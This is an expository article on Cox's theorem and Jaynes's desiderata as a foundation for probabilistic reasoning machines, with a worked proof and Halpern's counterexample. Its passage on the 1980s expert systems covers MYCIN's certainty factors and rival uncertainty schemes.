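# Cox's theorem and Jaynes's desiderata as a foundation for artificial reasoners

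## The programme of Cox and Jaynes and its use in artificial intelligence

Cox's theorem is a result in the foundations of probability, published by the American physicist Richard T. Cox in 1946. It concerns any reasoner that grades how believable statements are without knowing for certain which are true. If the grades are real numbers and meet a few requirements that look like common sense, they are probabilities, or become probabilities after a change of scale. The physicist Edwin T. Jaynes used this result to specify an imaginary reasoning robot, and since the 1980s researchers in artificial intelligence have cited it as a reason to build machines that reason by probability. The strength of that reason depends on exactly what the theorem proves and on whether its requirements assume more than they seem to.

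### Propositions, probabilities and Bayes' rule

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, whether or not anyone can find out which. Jaynes (1996), in *Probability Theory*, gave "Beethoven and Berlioz never met" as a proposition his robot could handle, and ruled out a comparison of the quality of their music as too vague. Three operations form new propositions from existing ones. "A and B" is true when both are true, "A or B" when at least one is, and "not A" when A is false. "Or" can be defined using the other two, since "A or B" means that A and B are not both false. Cox therefore sought only a rule for "and" and a rule for "not", which together cover every compound proposition.

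Probability theory gives each proposition a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The number depends on a state of information X, meaning everything the reasoner takes into account, so the usual notation is p(A|X), "the probability of A given X". Two rules do nearly all the work:

- Sum rule: p(A|X) + p(not A|X) = 1
- Product rule: p(A and B|X) = p(A|B and X) × p(B|X)

The more general sum rule for "or" follows from these: add the probabilities of A and of B, then subtract that of "A and B" so as not to count it twice. And because "A and B" is the same proposition as "B and A", the product rule has two equivalent forms. Setting them equal gives Bayes' rule:

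- p(A|B and X) = p(B|A and X) × p(A|X) / p(B|X)

De Vries's *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the rule with a medical example. One person in a hundred has a disease, and a test is positive for 95% of the ill and 15% of the healthy. Among 10,000 people, 100 are ill and 95 of them test positive, while 1,485 of the 9,900 healthy people also test positive. The probability that someone who tests positive has the disease is therefore 95 out of 1,580, or about 6%. Most people guess far higher because they confuse the probability of a positive test given the disease with the probability of the disease given a positive test.

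People who agree on these rules disagree about what the numbers measure. Frequentists define the probability of an event as the share of cases in which it occurs over a long run of repetitions, while Bayesians define it as a degree of belief given some information. De Vries imagines a lecturer who writes 57 on the back of a blackboard and asks the class to guess a whole number from 1 to 100. The probability of 57 is 1/100 for the students and 1 for the lecturer. When the board is turned round, the students' probability becomes 1, although the number has not changed. The AI researcher Peter Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, objected that the ratio of successes to trials has no value before the first trial and equals 1 after one successful trial. He granted that frequencies work well for large samples but wanted a definition that also covered small ones.

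Frequentists have one advantage here, because shares of a total obey the sum and product rules by counting alone. Nothing so simple forces beliefs to obey them, so anyone who prefers the Bayesian interpretation needs an argument that they should. Terenin and Draper (2015) recount in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti based such an argument on betting. He showed that someone whose beliefs break the rules can be led to accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens (a "Dutch book"). Cox's argument does not rely on betting.

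### What Cox set out to show

In a 1946 article in the *American Journal of Physics*, Cox stated axioms and derived the rules of probability from them with the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Cox (1961) expanded the article into a book, *The Algebra of Probable Inference*. In it he argued against the logician John Venn, a frequentist who doubted that inferences from testimony, memory and long calculations all follow the same laws.

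Cox answered by showing what they have in common. The more sums a bank statement contains, the more likely its final balance is to be wrong, because a single error spoils it, just as one bad throw ends a run of luck at dice. Testimony works the same way. Sir John Maundeville claimed in his *Travels* that Noah's Ark could still be seen on Mount Ararat on a clear day. To believe him, a reader must think it probable that he wrote from memory rather than fancy, that if he did, his memory was sound, and that if both are true, he or his informants had really seen the Ark. The reader judges how plausible each step is on the assumption that the earlier steps are true.

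Cox needed two axioms. The first is that the plausibility of a proposition on given evidence determines the plausibility of its negation on the same evidence. The second is that the plausibility of one proposition, together with the plausibility of another supposing the first is true, determines the plausibility that both are true. Cox assumed only that some function existed in each case. He then derived the specific rules, which are subtraction from 1 for negation and multiplication for two propositions both being true.

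Cox's theorem fixes the rules of probability only up to a choice of scale. Cox was happy with that, because he wanted principles that would hold on any scale. A staircase is equally steep whether the builder gives its pitch in degrees or as the ratio of rise to run. Similarly, a reasoner that reported the square of every probability would differ from ordinary probability theory only in notation. It would still multiply to get "and", but would need a clumsier formula for "not".

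### Jaynes's robot

Jaynes begins with a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery. The policeman concludes at once that the man is a thief. This is not a deduction, because the man might own the shop and have been coming home from a masquerade when a passing truck threw a stone through the glass. Yet the conclusion is nearly as compelling as a deduction, and it rests on past experience. If policemen met such scenes every night and the man always turned out to be innocent, they would soon stop paying attention.

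Jaynes wanted the rules behind this kind of reasoning. He thought that arguments about how human brains do it produced more heat than progress, so he asked instead how one might design a machine that reasons well from incomplete information. His demands on it, which he called desiderata because they express goals and not truths, were these:

- I. The robot represents degrees of plausibility by real numbers.
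- II. Its reasoning agrees in direction with common sense.
- IIIa. If it can reach a conclusion by several routes, every route gives the same result.
- IIIb. It uses all the evidence it has that bears on the question.
- IIIc. It represents equivalent states of knowledge by equal plausibilities.

Jaynes defended the first desideratum with an argument about hardware. He argued that a physical brain has to store a plausibility as something physical, such as a voltage or a binary number. That is a fair reason to use numbers of some sort, but a weak reason to use only one per proposition, since a machine can store two voltages as easily as one. Jaynes acknowledged that people judge a proposition along many dimensions at once, such as whether it is plausible, important or welcome, but said he wanted a consistent theory with only one.

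The demand for common sense specifies the direction in which plausibilities should change, but not by how much. Suppose new information makes A more plausible and leaves the plausibility of B given A unchanged. Then "not A" must become less plausible, and "A and B" must not. Jaynes added a continuity condition, that a tiny change in one plausibility should cause only tiny changes in the others, and admitted that it was hard to state precisely at that stage.

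The mathematical derivation relies on the consistency demand that different routes to a conclusion agree. A robot can build up "A and B and C" by joining the first two propositions and then adding the third, or by starting from the last two. Requiring both routes to end at the same number tightly constrains the function for "and". The demand to use all the evidence forbids the robot to keep only what suits a favoured conclusion. Only the demand that equal states of knowledge get equal plausibilities can yield numerical values. If the robot knows only that a die has six faces, swapping the labels on the faces does not change what it knows, so each face must get 1/6. Jaynes classed the use of real numbers, common sense and the agreement of routes as "structural" requirements on the robot's inner workings, and the other two demands as "interface" conditions between the robot and the world.

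He then claimed that the rules of probability are the only rules for handling plausibilities that meet these demands. The claim is broadly right, but Terenin and Draper point out that his proof is incorrect as written, because it relies on equations that require more distinct plausibility values than a finite set of propositions necessarily provides.

### The dispute over uncertainty in the 1980s

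Jaynes's robot was a teaching device, but by the 1980s people were building something like it. Expert systems were programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, most of which hold only some of the time. Few designers used probability to express this uncertainty. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, attached "certainty factors" to its rules. Other systems used fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be true to a degree, or belief functions, which give a proposition two numbers instead of one. The computer scientist Simon Parsons recalls in *The Knowledge Engineering Review* that the mainstream view was that probability needed too much computation and data for realistic use. Researchers who disagreed felt they were not getting a fair hearing, and in 1985 they started their own conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

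Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability*, published that same year, argued that the rival schemes were unnecessary. His list of requirements is close to Jaynes's, and he credited Cox with proving that only probability satisfies them. Elsewhere, in words that Terenin and Draper quote, he called the theorem the "strongest argument for the use of standard (Bayesian) probability theory".

Cheeseman also made a more practical argument, about a medical rule that gave a weight of 0.7 to the hypothesis that an organism is *Streptococcus* if it showed three particular features. The expert behind the rule accepted 0.7 as a probability but was uneasy that "not *Streptococcus*" then had probability 0.3, since the features were not evidence against *Streptococcus*. The system's designers concluded that evidence for and evidence against a hypothesis must be tracked separately. Cheeseman replied that they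 had overlooked the expert's prior probability. If the probability of *Streptococcus* was 0.01 before the observations, the evidence raised it to 0.7 and lowered the probability of the negation from 0.99 to 0.3, so the 0.3 should not be read as support for the negation.

In *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*, Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz (1986) used the theorem more carefully, breaking its premises into seven properties: propositions have clear meanings; a single real number expresses each degree of belief; every clear proposition has such a number; beliefs may depend on other beliefs; belief in "Q and R" is a function of belief in Q and belief in R given Q; belief in "not Q" falls as belief in Q rises; and equivalent propositions get equal belief. Anyone who accepts all seven is committed to probability, so a rival scheme must reject at least one,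 and it is useful to compare schemes by which properties they reject.

One form of fuzzy logic drops the requirement that propositions have clear meanings, since it assigns beliefs to statements like "the ball is large". Horvitz and colleagues thought this harmless when the question is whether someone of four foot ten is short, but less so when a surgeon tells a patient that cancer is "somewhat likely". Another form sets the belief in "A and B" to the smaller of the beliefs in A and in B, which violates the property for "and". For example, if B is "not A" and both have belief 0.5, the rule assigns 0.5 to "A and B", which is a contradiction. Belief functions drop the assumption that every clear proposition has a definite degree of belief.

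MYCIN's certainty factors fared worst, because their definition contradicts the formula for combining them. A positive certainty factor is defined as the rise in the probability of a hypothesis divided by the largest rise possible, with a matching formula for falls. The *Streptococcus* rule scores about +0.70 on this definition and its negation about −0.70, so the expert's unease was justified and Cheeseman's diagnosis was correct. But MYCIN's formula for combining two pieces of evidence gives the same answer in either order, while the definition implies that the order can matter. Later work repaired the scheme, and the repaired version turned out to be ordinary probability with strong independence assumptions.

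In AI, the theorem is most useful for finding out which properties a rival scheme lacks. It does not refute a scheme whose inventor rejects a property on purpose, as the defenders of belief functions did. It also does not answer the complaint about computation and data, which Cheeseman had to address separately by proposing assumptions that fill in missing probabilities. Clark, in *AI and the Management of Uncertainty*, reported a growing suspicion that the whole argument had become too technical.

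### The argument in 2026

Cox's argument is still used in AI, although expert systems have gone out of fashion. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, proposes probability as the core language of AI and says that anyone who accepts Cox's assumptions is in effect forced to accept it. He also offers other reasons, including the simplicity of probability's two basic rules and their fit with everyday reasoning. He acknowledges that exact inference is NP-hard in almost all probabilistic models, which means that no known method avoids running times that grow explosively with the size of the problem. Probabilistic circuits, his subject, are models with a restricted structure that makes many exact answers feasible to compute.

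De Vries also starts from Cox's theorem but goes further. He aims for a theory for robots, called active inference, in which perception, learning and control all consist in reducing a single quantity, the variational free energy. In his argument, Cox's theorem justifies the sum and product rules, which in turn justify Bayesian machine learning. Exact Bayesian learning usually takes too much computation, so he replaces it with an approximation. De Vries warns that departures from Bayes' rule may break Cox's axioms, yet the robot he describes departs from the rule whenever its approximation is inexact. He presents no benchmark comparisons, so the case for the design is still theoretical.

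The theorem also appears in neighbouring fields. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) uses it to introduce engineers to probability, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) moves from Cox's logic of propositions to his later logic of questions, which ranks questions by how much information their answers are expected to provide.

### Four separate claims

People who argue from Cox's theorem to the design of a machine tend to conflate four claims. The weakest is that degrees of belief that meet the requirements can be rescaled to probabilities. The next two, in order of strength, are that these degrees of belief should have particular values and that they should change by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. The strongest is that engineers should build agents that hold such beliefs and act on them.

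Given its premises, Cox's theorem proves the claim about rescaling, but it does not determine the values of the probabilities. In the medical example, if one person in ten has the disease instead of one in a hundred, the same rules give a 41% chance of illness after a positive test instead of 6%, and both calculations are correct. In 1986, Horvitz and colleagues distinguished "belief entailment", the consistent spread of belief from some propositions to others, from the earlier tasks of choosing which propositions to consider and assigning the first beliefs. Cox's theorem covers belief entailment. Jaynes's demand for equal plausibilities in equal states of knowledge also helps assign first beliefs, but in the simple form above it does so only where the possibilities are symmetric. Jaynes himself regarded the principles for assigning probabilities as fully half of the theory that applications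 need.

Learning by Bayes' rule requires one assumption beyond the product rule. Bayes' rule relates the plausibility of A given X to the plausibility of A given both X and some evidence E, and a reasoner can work out both before any evidence arrives. Conditionalisation is the further requirement that the reasoner adopt the second plausibility as its new belief when it actually learns E. Jaynes's robot satisfies this requirement by design, because its plausibilities always depend on everything it has been told, provided that the way they depend on it stays fixed over time. De Vries credits Cox with the correct calculus for updating beliefs but does not address this step.

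Cox's premises include no choices or preferences. An agent with faultless probabilities must still rank outcomes before it can prefer one act to another, so Peharz turns to decision theory, where the best choice is the one with the smallest expected loss. The premises also leave out how much computation the probabilities require, which was the mainstream objection in 1985 and is the reason Peharz studies circuits.

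## The theorem and its proof, step by step

Jaynes's desiderata are too loose to serve as the premises of a proof, since "agreement with common sense" is not a mathematical condition. In *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, Van Horn (2003) replaced them with five exact requirements, R1 to R5, and derived the rules of probability from those. He gives a reason for each requirement and admits when the reason is weak, which makes his version a good one to follow.

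An atomic proposition contains no "and", "or" or "not", and compound propositions combine atomic ones. A state of information X concerns some set of atomic propositions and all their compounds. It can include soft information, which affects plausibilities without making any proposition certain. In his notation, (A|X) is the plausibility of A given X, and (A|B,X) is the plausibility of A after the reasoner adds to X the information that B is true. X is consistent if it never makes both a proposition and its negation certain.

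### The five requirements

- R1: (A|X) is a single real number, and there is a value T that no plausibility exceeds.

At this stage, a higher number means only that a proposition is more plausible. T is the value for known truths, and it need not be 1. If truth is infinite on some scale, the arctangent function can map that scale to a finite interval while preserving order. Van Horn defends R1 on the grounds that people measure every other magnitude, from time to temperature, with real numbers, and that one number is the simplest choice. He concedes that Bayesians and their rivals differ most over R1, because single numbers make any two propositions comparable.

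- R2, part 1: If A and A′ are logically equivalent, then (A|X) = (A′|X).
- R2, part 2: If A is a tautology, then (A|X) = T.
- R2, part 3: (A|B,C,X) = (A|B and C,X).
- R2, part 4: If X is consistent and (not A|X) is less than T, then X with A added is also consistent.

These four parts make plausibility agree with ordinary propositional logic. Equivalent propositions are interchangeable in logic, so they should get the same grade. A tautology is true whatever the facts ("it is raining or it is not raining"), so it should get the top grade. Under part 3, learning B and then C amounts to learning "B and C". Under part 4, if X leaves some chance that A is true, adding A to X cannot produce a contradiction. But R2 assumes that the reasoner recognises every tautology, however long.

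- R3: There is a function S, nowhere increasing, such that (not A|X) = S(A|X) for every A and every consistent X.

In ordinary logic the truth value of A determines that of "not A", and R3 extends this to plausibilities. If the two plausibilities could vary independently, a reasoner would need two numbers to describe its uncertainty about A, so anyone who rejects R1 because they think one number is not enough will also reject R3. S must be a non-increasing function because becoming more certain that A is true should never make a reasoner more certain that A is false. R3 also gives the scale a lowest value, L = S(T), for propositions that are certainly false.

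- R4: There is a non-empty set of plausibility values, dense between L and T, such that for any three values y₁, y₂ and y₃ in the set, some consistent X has atomic propositions A₁, A₂ and A₃ with (A₁|X) = y₁, (A₂|A₁,X) = y₂ and (A₃|A₂,A₁,X) = y₃.

"Dense" means that the set contains a value between any two numbers from L to T. The fractions between 0 and 1 are dense, so a reasoner could do without irrational plausibilities. Van Horn justifies the density requirement by arguing that a logic should work on any subject, so it should at least handle three unrelated propositions, however plausible each is. Critics find the requirement unreasonable for problems with finitely many propositions.

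- R5: There is a continuous function F, strictly increasing in both inputs wherever they exceed L, such that (A and B|X) = F((A|B,X), (B|X)).

Continuity is Jaynes's ban on sudden jumps. Strict increase, as R5 requires it, means that if one input rises and the other does not fall, "A and B" must become more plausible. Nearly everyone accepts the weaker condition that "A and B" cannot become less plausible, but Van Horn reports that some people do not share the stronger intuition. Cox's 1946 article instead assumed that F and S could be differentiated twice, but Van Horn found that its proof also relies on an unstated assumption of strict increase or decrease.

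### Why "A and B" depends on those two plausibilities

R5 makes a choice that needs a defence. The plausibility of "A and B" might depend on any of four numbers: (A|X), (B|X), (A|B,X) and (B|A,X). These four have 15 non-empty subsets. Since "A and B" is equivalent to "B and A", swapping the letters turns some subsets into others, and nine distinct candidates remain. Van Horn tried to eliminate as many as possible by feeding them extreme cases. Four fail at once:

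| F depends only on | Test case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (A\|X) | A is a tautology | F(T) = (B\|X) for every B |
| (A\|B,X) | A and B are the same proposition | F(T) = (A\|X) for every A |
| (A\|X) and (A\|B,X) | A is a tautology | F(T,T) = (B\|X) for every B |
| (A\|B,X) and (B\|A,X) | A and B are the same proposition | F(T,T) = (A\|X) for every A |

Each result makes one fixed number equal to every plausibility, which is impossible because R4 guarantees that there are infinitely many.

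Most people would first try F((A|X), (B|X)), which fails less directly. Suppose heads and tails each have plausibility h. "Heads and heads" is just "heads", so F(h,h) = h. "Heads and tails" is impossible, so F(h,h) = L. F(h,h) cannot equal both, so the function could exist only if no proposition were ever exactly as plausible as its negation. Van Horn shows that it would also have to be discontinuous. The separate plausibilities of A and B do not show how the two propositions bear on each other. In Jaynes's example, it is quite plausible that the next person you meet has a blue left eye, and quite plausible that this person has a brown right eye, but hardly plausible that both are true.

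All four remaining options use (A|B,X) and (B|X). One uses only these, and the others add (A|X), (B|A,X) or both. The engineer Myron Tribus claimed in 1969 to have ruled out the longer ones, but Van Horn was not persuaded, because the argument relies on plausibilities given contradictory information, which a reasoner can set to any value. He admitted having "no completely compelling reason" to pick one option over another and chose the simplest. Jaynes offers some intuitive support for that choice. To decide whether "A and B" is true, the robot can first decide whether B is true and then, if it is, whether A is true given B. If B is false, the plausibility of A does not matter.

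Podobnik and Živko (2005), in *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions*, tried to close the gap by requiring F to be differentiable and strictly increasing in each of its inputs. They replaced A with "A and B", which leaves the proposition "A and B" unchanged. The replacement also leaves (A|B,X) and (B|X) unchanged, but it raises (B|A,X) to T. So if F used those three inputs, one input would rise while the output stayed the same, which strict increase forbids. The candidate that adds (A|X) fails for a similar reason, because the replacement lowers that input without changing the output.

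Their argument fails for the candidate with all four inputs, because the replacement lowers one input and raises another, and the two changes can cancel. Podobnik and Živko exclude this candidate with calculus that assumes the four inputs can vary independently. In ordinary probability they can't, because P(A) × P(B|A) always equals P(B) × P(A|B). The square root of the product of all four inputs is strictly increasing in each of them and equals the probability of "A and B", so Van Horn's appeal to simplicity is still needed to exclude the four-input candidate. A later theorem, in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017), avoids the problem by assuming nothing about how the plausibility of "A and B" decomposes.

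### The product rule

The proof begins with Jaynes's two routes to "A and B and C". Let x = (A|B,C,X), y = (B|C,X) and z = (C|X). By R5, the two routes give:

- (A and (B and C)|X) = F(x, F(y,z))
- ((A and B) and C|X) = F(F(x,y), z)

The first line uses part 3 of R2 to treat "B and C" as two separate additions to X. By part 1 of R2 the two results must be equal, because the two propositions are equivalent. So

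- F(x, F(y,z)) = F(F(x,y), z)

Mathematicians call this the associativity equation, and Niels Henrik Abel studied a version of it in 1826. So far it holds only for triples of plausibilities that can occur together in this way. R4 ensures that such triples are dense, so the continuity of F extends the equation to all values from L to T.

The equation excludes many functions that look reasonable, such as averaging, which is continuous and strictly increasing. Averaging 0.2 with the average of 0.4 and 0.8 gives 0.4, but averaging 0.2 and 0.4 first and then averaging the result with 0.8 gives 0.55. A robot that combined plausibilities by averaging would therefore reach different conclusions depending on how it grouped them.

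The mathematician János Aczél found all the continuous, strictly increasing solutions. For each one there is a continuous, strictly increasing function g such that g(F(x,y)) = g(x) + g(y), so F is addition on another scale. His proof takes eleven pages, but the idea is fairly simple. Combining a plausibility x with itself gives F(x,x), which is two copies of x, and F(x, F(x,x)) is three. Because F is associative, the grouping of the copies makes no difference, so combining m copies with n copies gives m + n copies. Because F is continuous and strictly increasing, there is also half a copy, the one value y for which F(y,y) = x, and likewise a quarter and an eighth. These fractions determine every value in between, so F is addition on a scale that counts copies. More copies make the conjunction less plausible, so g, which must increase with plausibility, is the number of copies with a minus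 sign.

Jaynes reproduces Cox's shorter proof, which assumes that F is differentiable. Let F₁ and F₂ be the rates at which F changes with its first and second inputs, G the ratio F₂/F₁, and v the value F(y,z).

1. Differentiate the associativity equation with respect to x, then with respect to y, and divide one result by the other. This gives G(x,v) × F₁(y,z) = G(x,y).
2. Multiply both sides by G(y,z). This gives G(x,v) × F₂(y,z) = G(x,y) × G(y,z).
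3. The right side in step 1 does not contain z, so the left side cannot vary with z. Differentiating the left side of step 1 by z gives the same expression as differentiating the left side of step 2 by y. So G(x,y) × G(y,z) cannot vary with y, which is possible only if G(x,y) = r × H(x)/H(y) for some function H and constant r.
4. Substitute this back and integrate. The result is w(F(y,z)) = w(y) × w(z)^r, where w(x) is the exponential of the integral of 1/H(x). Putting this into the associativity equation forces r = 1.

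On Aczél's route, w is the exponential of g, since exponentials turn sums into products. Either way, R5 now gives the product rule:

- w(A and B|X) = w(A|B,X) × w(B|X)

The new scale assigns 1 to certain truth and 0 to certain falsehood. If D is a tautology, "D and A" is equivalent to A, so w(A|X) = w(T) × w(A|X), which gives w(T) = 1. Now suppose w(L) were some positive number k. By R4, there are propositions A₁ and A₂ for which w(A₁|X) and w(A₂|A₁,X) are equal and lie between k and the square root of k. Their product is less than k, so "A₁ and A₂" would be less plausible than a proposition known to be false. This is absurd, so w(L) = 0.

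### The sum rule

The negation function is next. Let S now stand for that function on the w scale, so that w(not A|X) = S(w(A|X)). Since "not not A" is equivalent to A, R2 and R3 give a first identity:

- S(S(x)) = x

S therefore never takes the same value twice. Since R3 requires that S not increase, S is strictly decreasing. It is also continuous, because a jump would leave a gap in the plausibility values, which R4 rules out.

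Double negation still leaves many candidates for S. One is S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x), which falls from 1 to 0 and is its own inverse. To narrow them down, the proof computes the plausibility of "B and not A" in two ways. Let B be "it will rain tomorrow" and A be "it will be windy tomorrow". Let y = w(B|X) be the plausibility of rain, and x = w(A and B|X) the plausibility of rain with wind.

By the product rule, the plausibility of wind given rain is x/y, so the plausibility of no wind given rain is S(x/y). Rain without wind therefore has plausibility y × S(x/y).

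The other way starts with C, "rain and wind will not both come", which has plausibility S(x). If there is no rain, C is true automatically, so "no rain and C" is equivalent to "no rain" and has plausibility S(y). By the product rule, the plausibility of no rain given C is S(y)/S(x), and that of rain given C is S(S(y)/S(x)). Rain together with C is rain without wind, so the two calculations must agree:

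- y × S(x/y) = S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x))

This step uses R5 through the product rule, R3 for the negations and part 1 of R2 for the equivalences. Part 4 of R2 guarantees that the reasoner can add C to X without contradiction if x < 1. R4 and continuity extend the identity to all x and y with 0 < x ≤ y < 1.

Suppose rain has the value 0.5 and rain with wind has the value 0.1. We can calculate the value of rain without wind in two ways, and the results must agree. With S(x) = 1 − x, the first calculation gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the second gives 0.9 × (1 − 0.5/0.9) = 0.4. With S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x), the first gives 0.333 and the second gives 0.344, so that function is ruled out.

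Cox and Jaynes solved the equations by assuming that S is differentiable. The only solutions are S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m), where m is a positive constant, and this means that the mth powers of the values for A and "not A" add up to 1. Now define p as w raised to the power m. The product rule survives, because a power of a product is the product of the powers, and the negation function becomes 1 − x:

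- p(A and B|X) = p(A|B,X) × p(B|X)
- p(A|X) + p(not A|X) = 1

Van Horn avoids assuming differentiability by choosing the power first. S falls continuously from 1 to 0, so exactly one value a satisfies S(a) = a, the value at which a proposition and its negation are equally plausible. He raises w to the power that turns a into 1/2. He then relies on a series of lemmas by the logician Jeff Paris, who proved that 1 − x is the only continuous, strictly decreasing function that satisfies both identities and maps 1/2 to itself.

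### A robot that reports squares

The robot in the earlier example reports the square of every probability. If A has probability 0.3, the robot assigns 0.09 to A and 0.49 to "not A". These add up to 0.58, so the robot seems to break the sum rule. It still handles conjunctions by multiplying. If B has probability 0.5 given A, the robot assigns 0.25 to B given A and computes 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.0225 for "A and B", which is the square of the correct probability, 0.15.

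This robot can satisfy all five requirements. Its conjunction function is multiplication, and its negation function is S(x) = (1 − √x)², so if a proposition has plausibility 0.09, its negation has plausibility 0.49, and vice versa. Van Horn's procedure converts these plausibilities to probabilities by raising them to the power that turns the fixed point of S into 1/2. The fixed point is 0.25, so the power is one half. The square roots of 0.09 and 0.49 are 0.3 and 0.7, which add up to 1.

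The reported numbers can look even less like probabilities. Podobnik and Živko consider a reasoner that reports the natural logarithm of each probability, so certainty is 0 and everything else is negative. To combine A with B given A, the reasoner adds −1.20 and −0.69 to get about −1.90, which is the logarithm of 0.15. The usual scale is special only because its rules are the simplest. It is the only scale that keeps the order of plausibilities and obeys both the product rule and the sum rule exactly, since the product rule holds for any positive power of p but the sum rule holds only for p itself.

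### Why F must be strictly increasing

Taking the smaller of two numbers is a natural way to grade a conjunction, on the principle that a conjunction is only as credible as its less credible part. The function F(x,y) = min(x,y) is continuous and associative. It never falls when an input rises, but it often stays the same: min(0.2, 0.5) and min(0.2, 0.9) are both 0.2. The computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade combined it with S(x) = 1 − x to get a system of beliefs that has conjunction and negation functions but cannot be rescaled into probability. Halpern uses this example in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* to prove that the theorem needs more than the existence of those two functions.

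A race between three horses shows what goes wrong. Suppose the plausibility of winning is 0.2 for Ash and 0.5 each for Birch and Cedar. Exactly one horse will win, so "Ash or Birch wins" is the negation of "Cedar wins" and gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If Cedar drops out, suppose Ash has 0.2 and Birch 0.8. The conjunction rule, which takes the smaller value, then gives back the original plausibilities, with min(0.8, 0.5) = 0.5 for Birch and min(0.2, 0.5) = 0.2 for Ash. The rule also works if Birch drops out, with 0.2 for Ash and 0.8 for Cedar, and if Ash drops out, with 0.5 each for Birch and Cedar.

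Yet "Birch wins" and "Ash or Birch wins" both have plausibility 0.5, so any change of scale would have to give them the same probability. The difference between those probabilities is the probability that Ash wins, which would have to be 0. But a contradiction has plausibility 0 and probability 0, while "Ash wins" has plausibility 0.2, and a one-to-one change of scale cannot send both 0.2 and 0 to 0. Aczél's method of counting copies also fails here, because min(x,x) = x, so combining two copies of a plausibility gives the same value as one.

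The theorem therefore needs strict increase, but someone who grades a conjunction by its weakest link (the minimum rule) can reject that assumption without contradicting logic. Strict increase is still the better assumption for long arguments, like the bank statement that Cox used against Venn. Suppose a balance depends on 100 additions, each with a plausibility of 0.99 of being right given that the earlier ones are. The minimum rule gives the final balance a plausibility of 0.99, the same as for a single addition, while multiplication gives about 0.37.

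### How far the conclusion reaches

If a system of plausibilities meets R1 to R5, there is a continuous, strictly increasing function p that turns the plausibilities into probabilities. Propositions certain to be false get 0, those certain to be true get 1, and the product and sum rules hold. In this sense the system is isomorphic to probability. The requirements are consistent, since ordinary probability theory satisfies them all.

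The two rules also extend to every other compound proposition. "A or B" is the negation of "not A and not B", so its probability is 1 − p(not A|X) × p(not B|not A,X). The sum rule turns this into p(A|X) + p(not A and B|X), and applying both rules again gives the general sum rule for "or". Four atomic propositions can be true or false in 16 combinations. Jaynes points out that once the robot has probabilities for those 16 cases, the rules determine the probability of all 65,536 propositions that can be built from the four with "and", "or" and "not".

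The 16 numbers themselves must come from elsewhere, like the share of ill people in the medical example.

The theorem also covers only finite sums. If no two of A₁ to Aₙ can be true together, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities, for any finite n. The same need not hold for an infinite list. In a lottery that picks one whole number from 1 upwards and favours none of them, every ticket must have probability 0, because any positive number, added up often enough, would exceed 1. Yet the probability that some ticket wins is 1. This is consistent with finite additivity but not with countable additivity, the version for infinite lists that most modern probability theory assumes. Terenin and Draper derive countable additivity by adding a continuity axiom, which requires that if each proposition in an infinite sequence implies the next and the sequence has A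 as its limit, the plausibilities rise towards that of A. Jaynes preferred to calculate with finitely many propositions and go to infinity only at the end, and only if the results approached a definite limit.

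## Halpern's counterexample and the versions of the theorem that survive it

The proof of the product rule depends on R4, the density requirement. Without it, the conjunction function F is guaranteed to be associative only for triples of plausibilities that some propositions A, B and C have. Jaynes's proof lacks this requirement, which leaves a gap because he worked almost entirely with finite sets of propositions.

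The gap is large for two fair dice, for example. They have 36 outcomes, so every conditional probability is a fraction with a denominator of at most 36. There are only 397 such fractions from 0 to 1, and the triples that occur are scattered points in a cube. Between those points, F can take any values that keep it continuous and increasing.

Jeff Paris remarked in 1994 that when someone fills in the details of Cox's proof, "some of the attractiveness of the original is lost". The computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed that the missing details matter in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999), where he constructed a set of beliefs whose F and S are smoother than Cox required, but which no change of scale can turn into probabilities.

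### Twelve worlds

A "world" here is one complete way that things might be, and exactly one of the twelve is actual. Halpern gives each world a weight. To begin with, the belief in a set of worlds is its share of the weight of all the worlds still open, which is ordinary probability. The worlds come in four groups of three, and each group fixes one value of F:

| Worlds | Weights | Value of F |
|---|---|---|
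| 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 6 | F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 8 (× 10⁴) | F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 3, 8, 8 (× 10⁸) | F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 3, 2, 14 (× 10¹⁸) | F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19 |

In the first group, worlds 1 and 2 together weigh 5 and all three weigh 11. World 1 therefore has belief 3/5 given "1 or 2" and 3/11 given the whole group, while "1 or 2" has belief 5/11 given the whole group. So F must map 3/5 and 5/11 to 3/11. Multiplication does this, and it also gives the values for the second and third groups.

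In the last group, Halpern moves a tiny weight, δ × 10¹⁸, from world 10 to world 11, but only when worlds 10, 11 and 12 are all still possible. Given "10, 11 or 12", world 10 then has belief (3 − δ)/19 instead of 3/19. The pair "10 or 11" keeps its belief of 5/19, because the weight moves within the pair. If world 12 is ruled out, the weight stays at world 10, which has belief 3/5 given "10 or 11".

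The table now supplies everything needed to test associativity on the triple 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19:

- F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19
- F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19

The results differ, so F is not associative. The agent never contradicts itself, because the four values come from four separate groups, and no three propositions about these twelve worlds have those plausibilities in a single chain.

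No one-to-one change of scale can turn these beliefs into probabilities. If g were such a change, then by the product rule the first and third groups would give g(3/19) = g(3/5) × g(5/11) × g(11/19), and the second and fourth would give the same product for g((3 − δ)/19). Two different beliefs would then have the same probability, so g could not be one-to-one.

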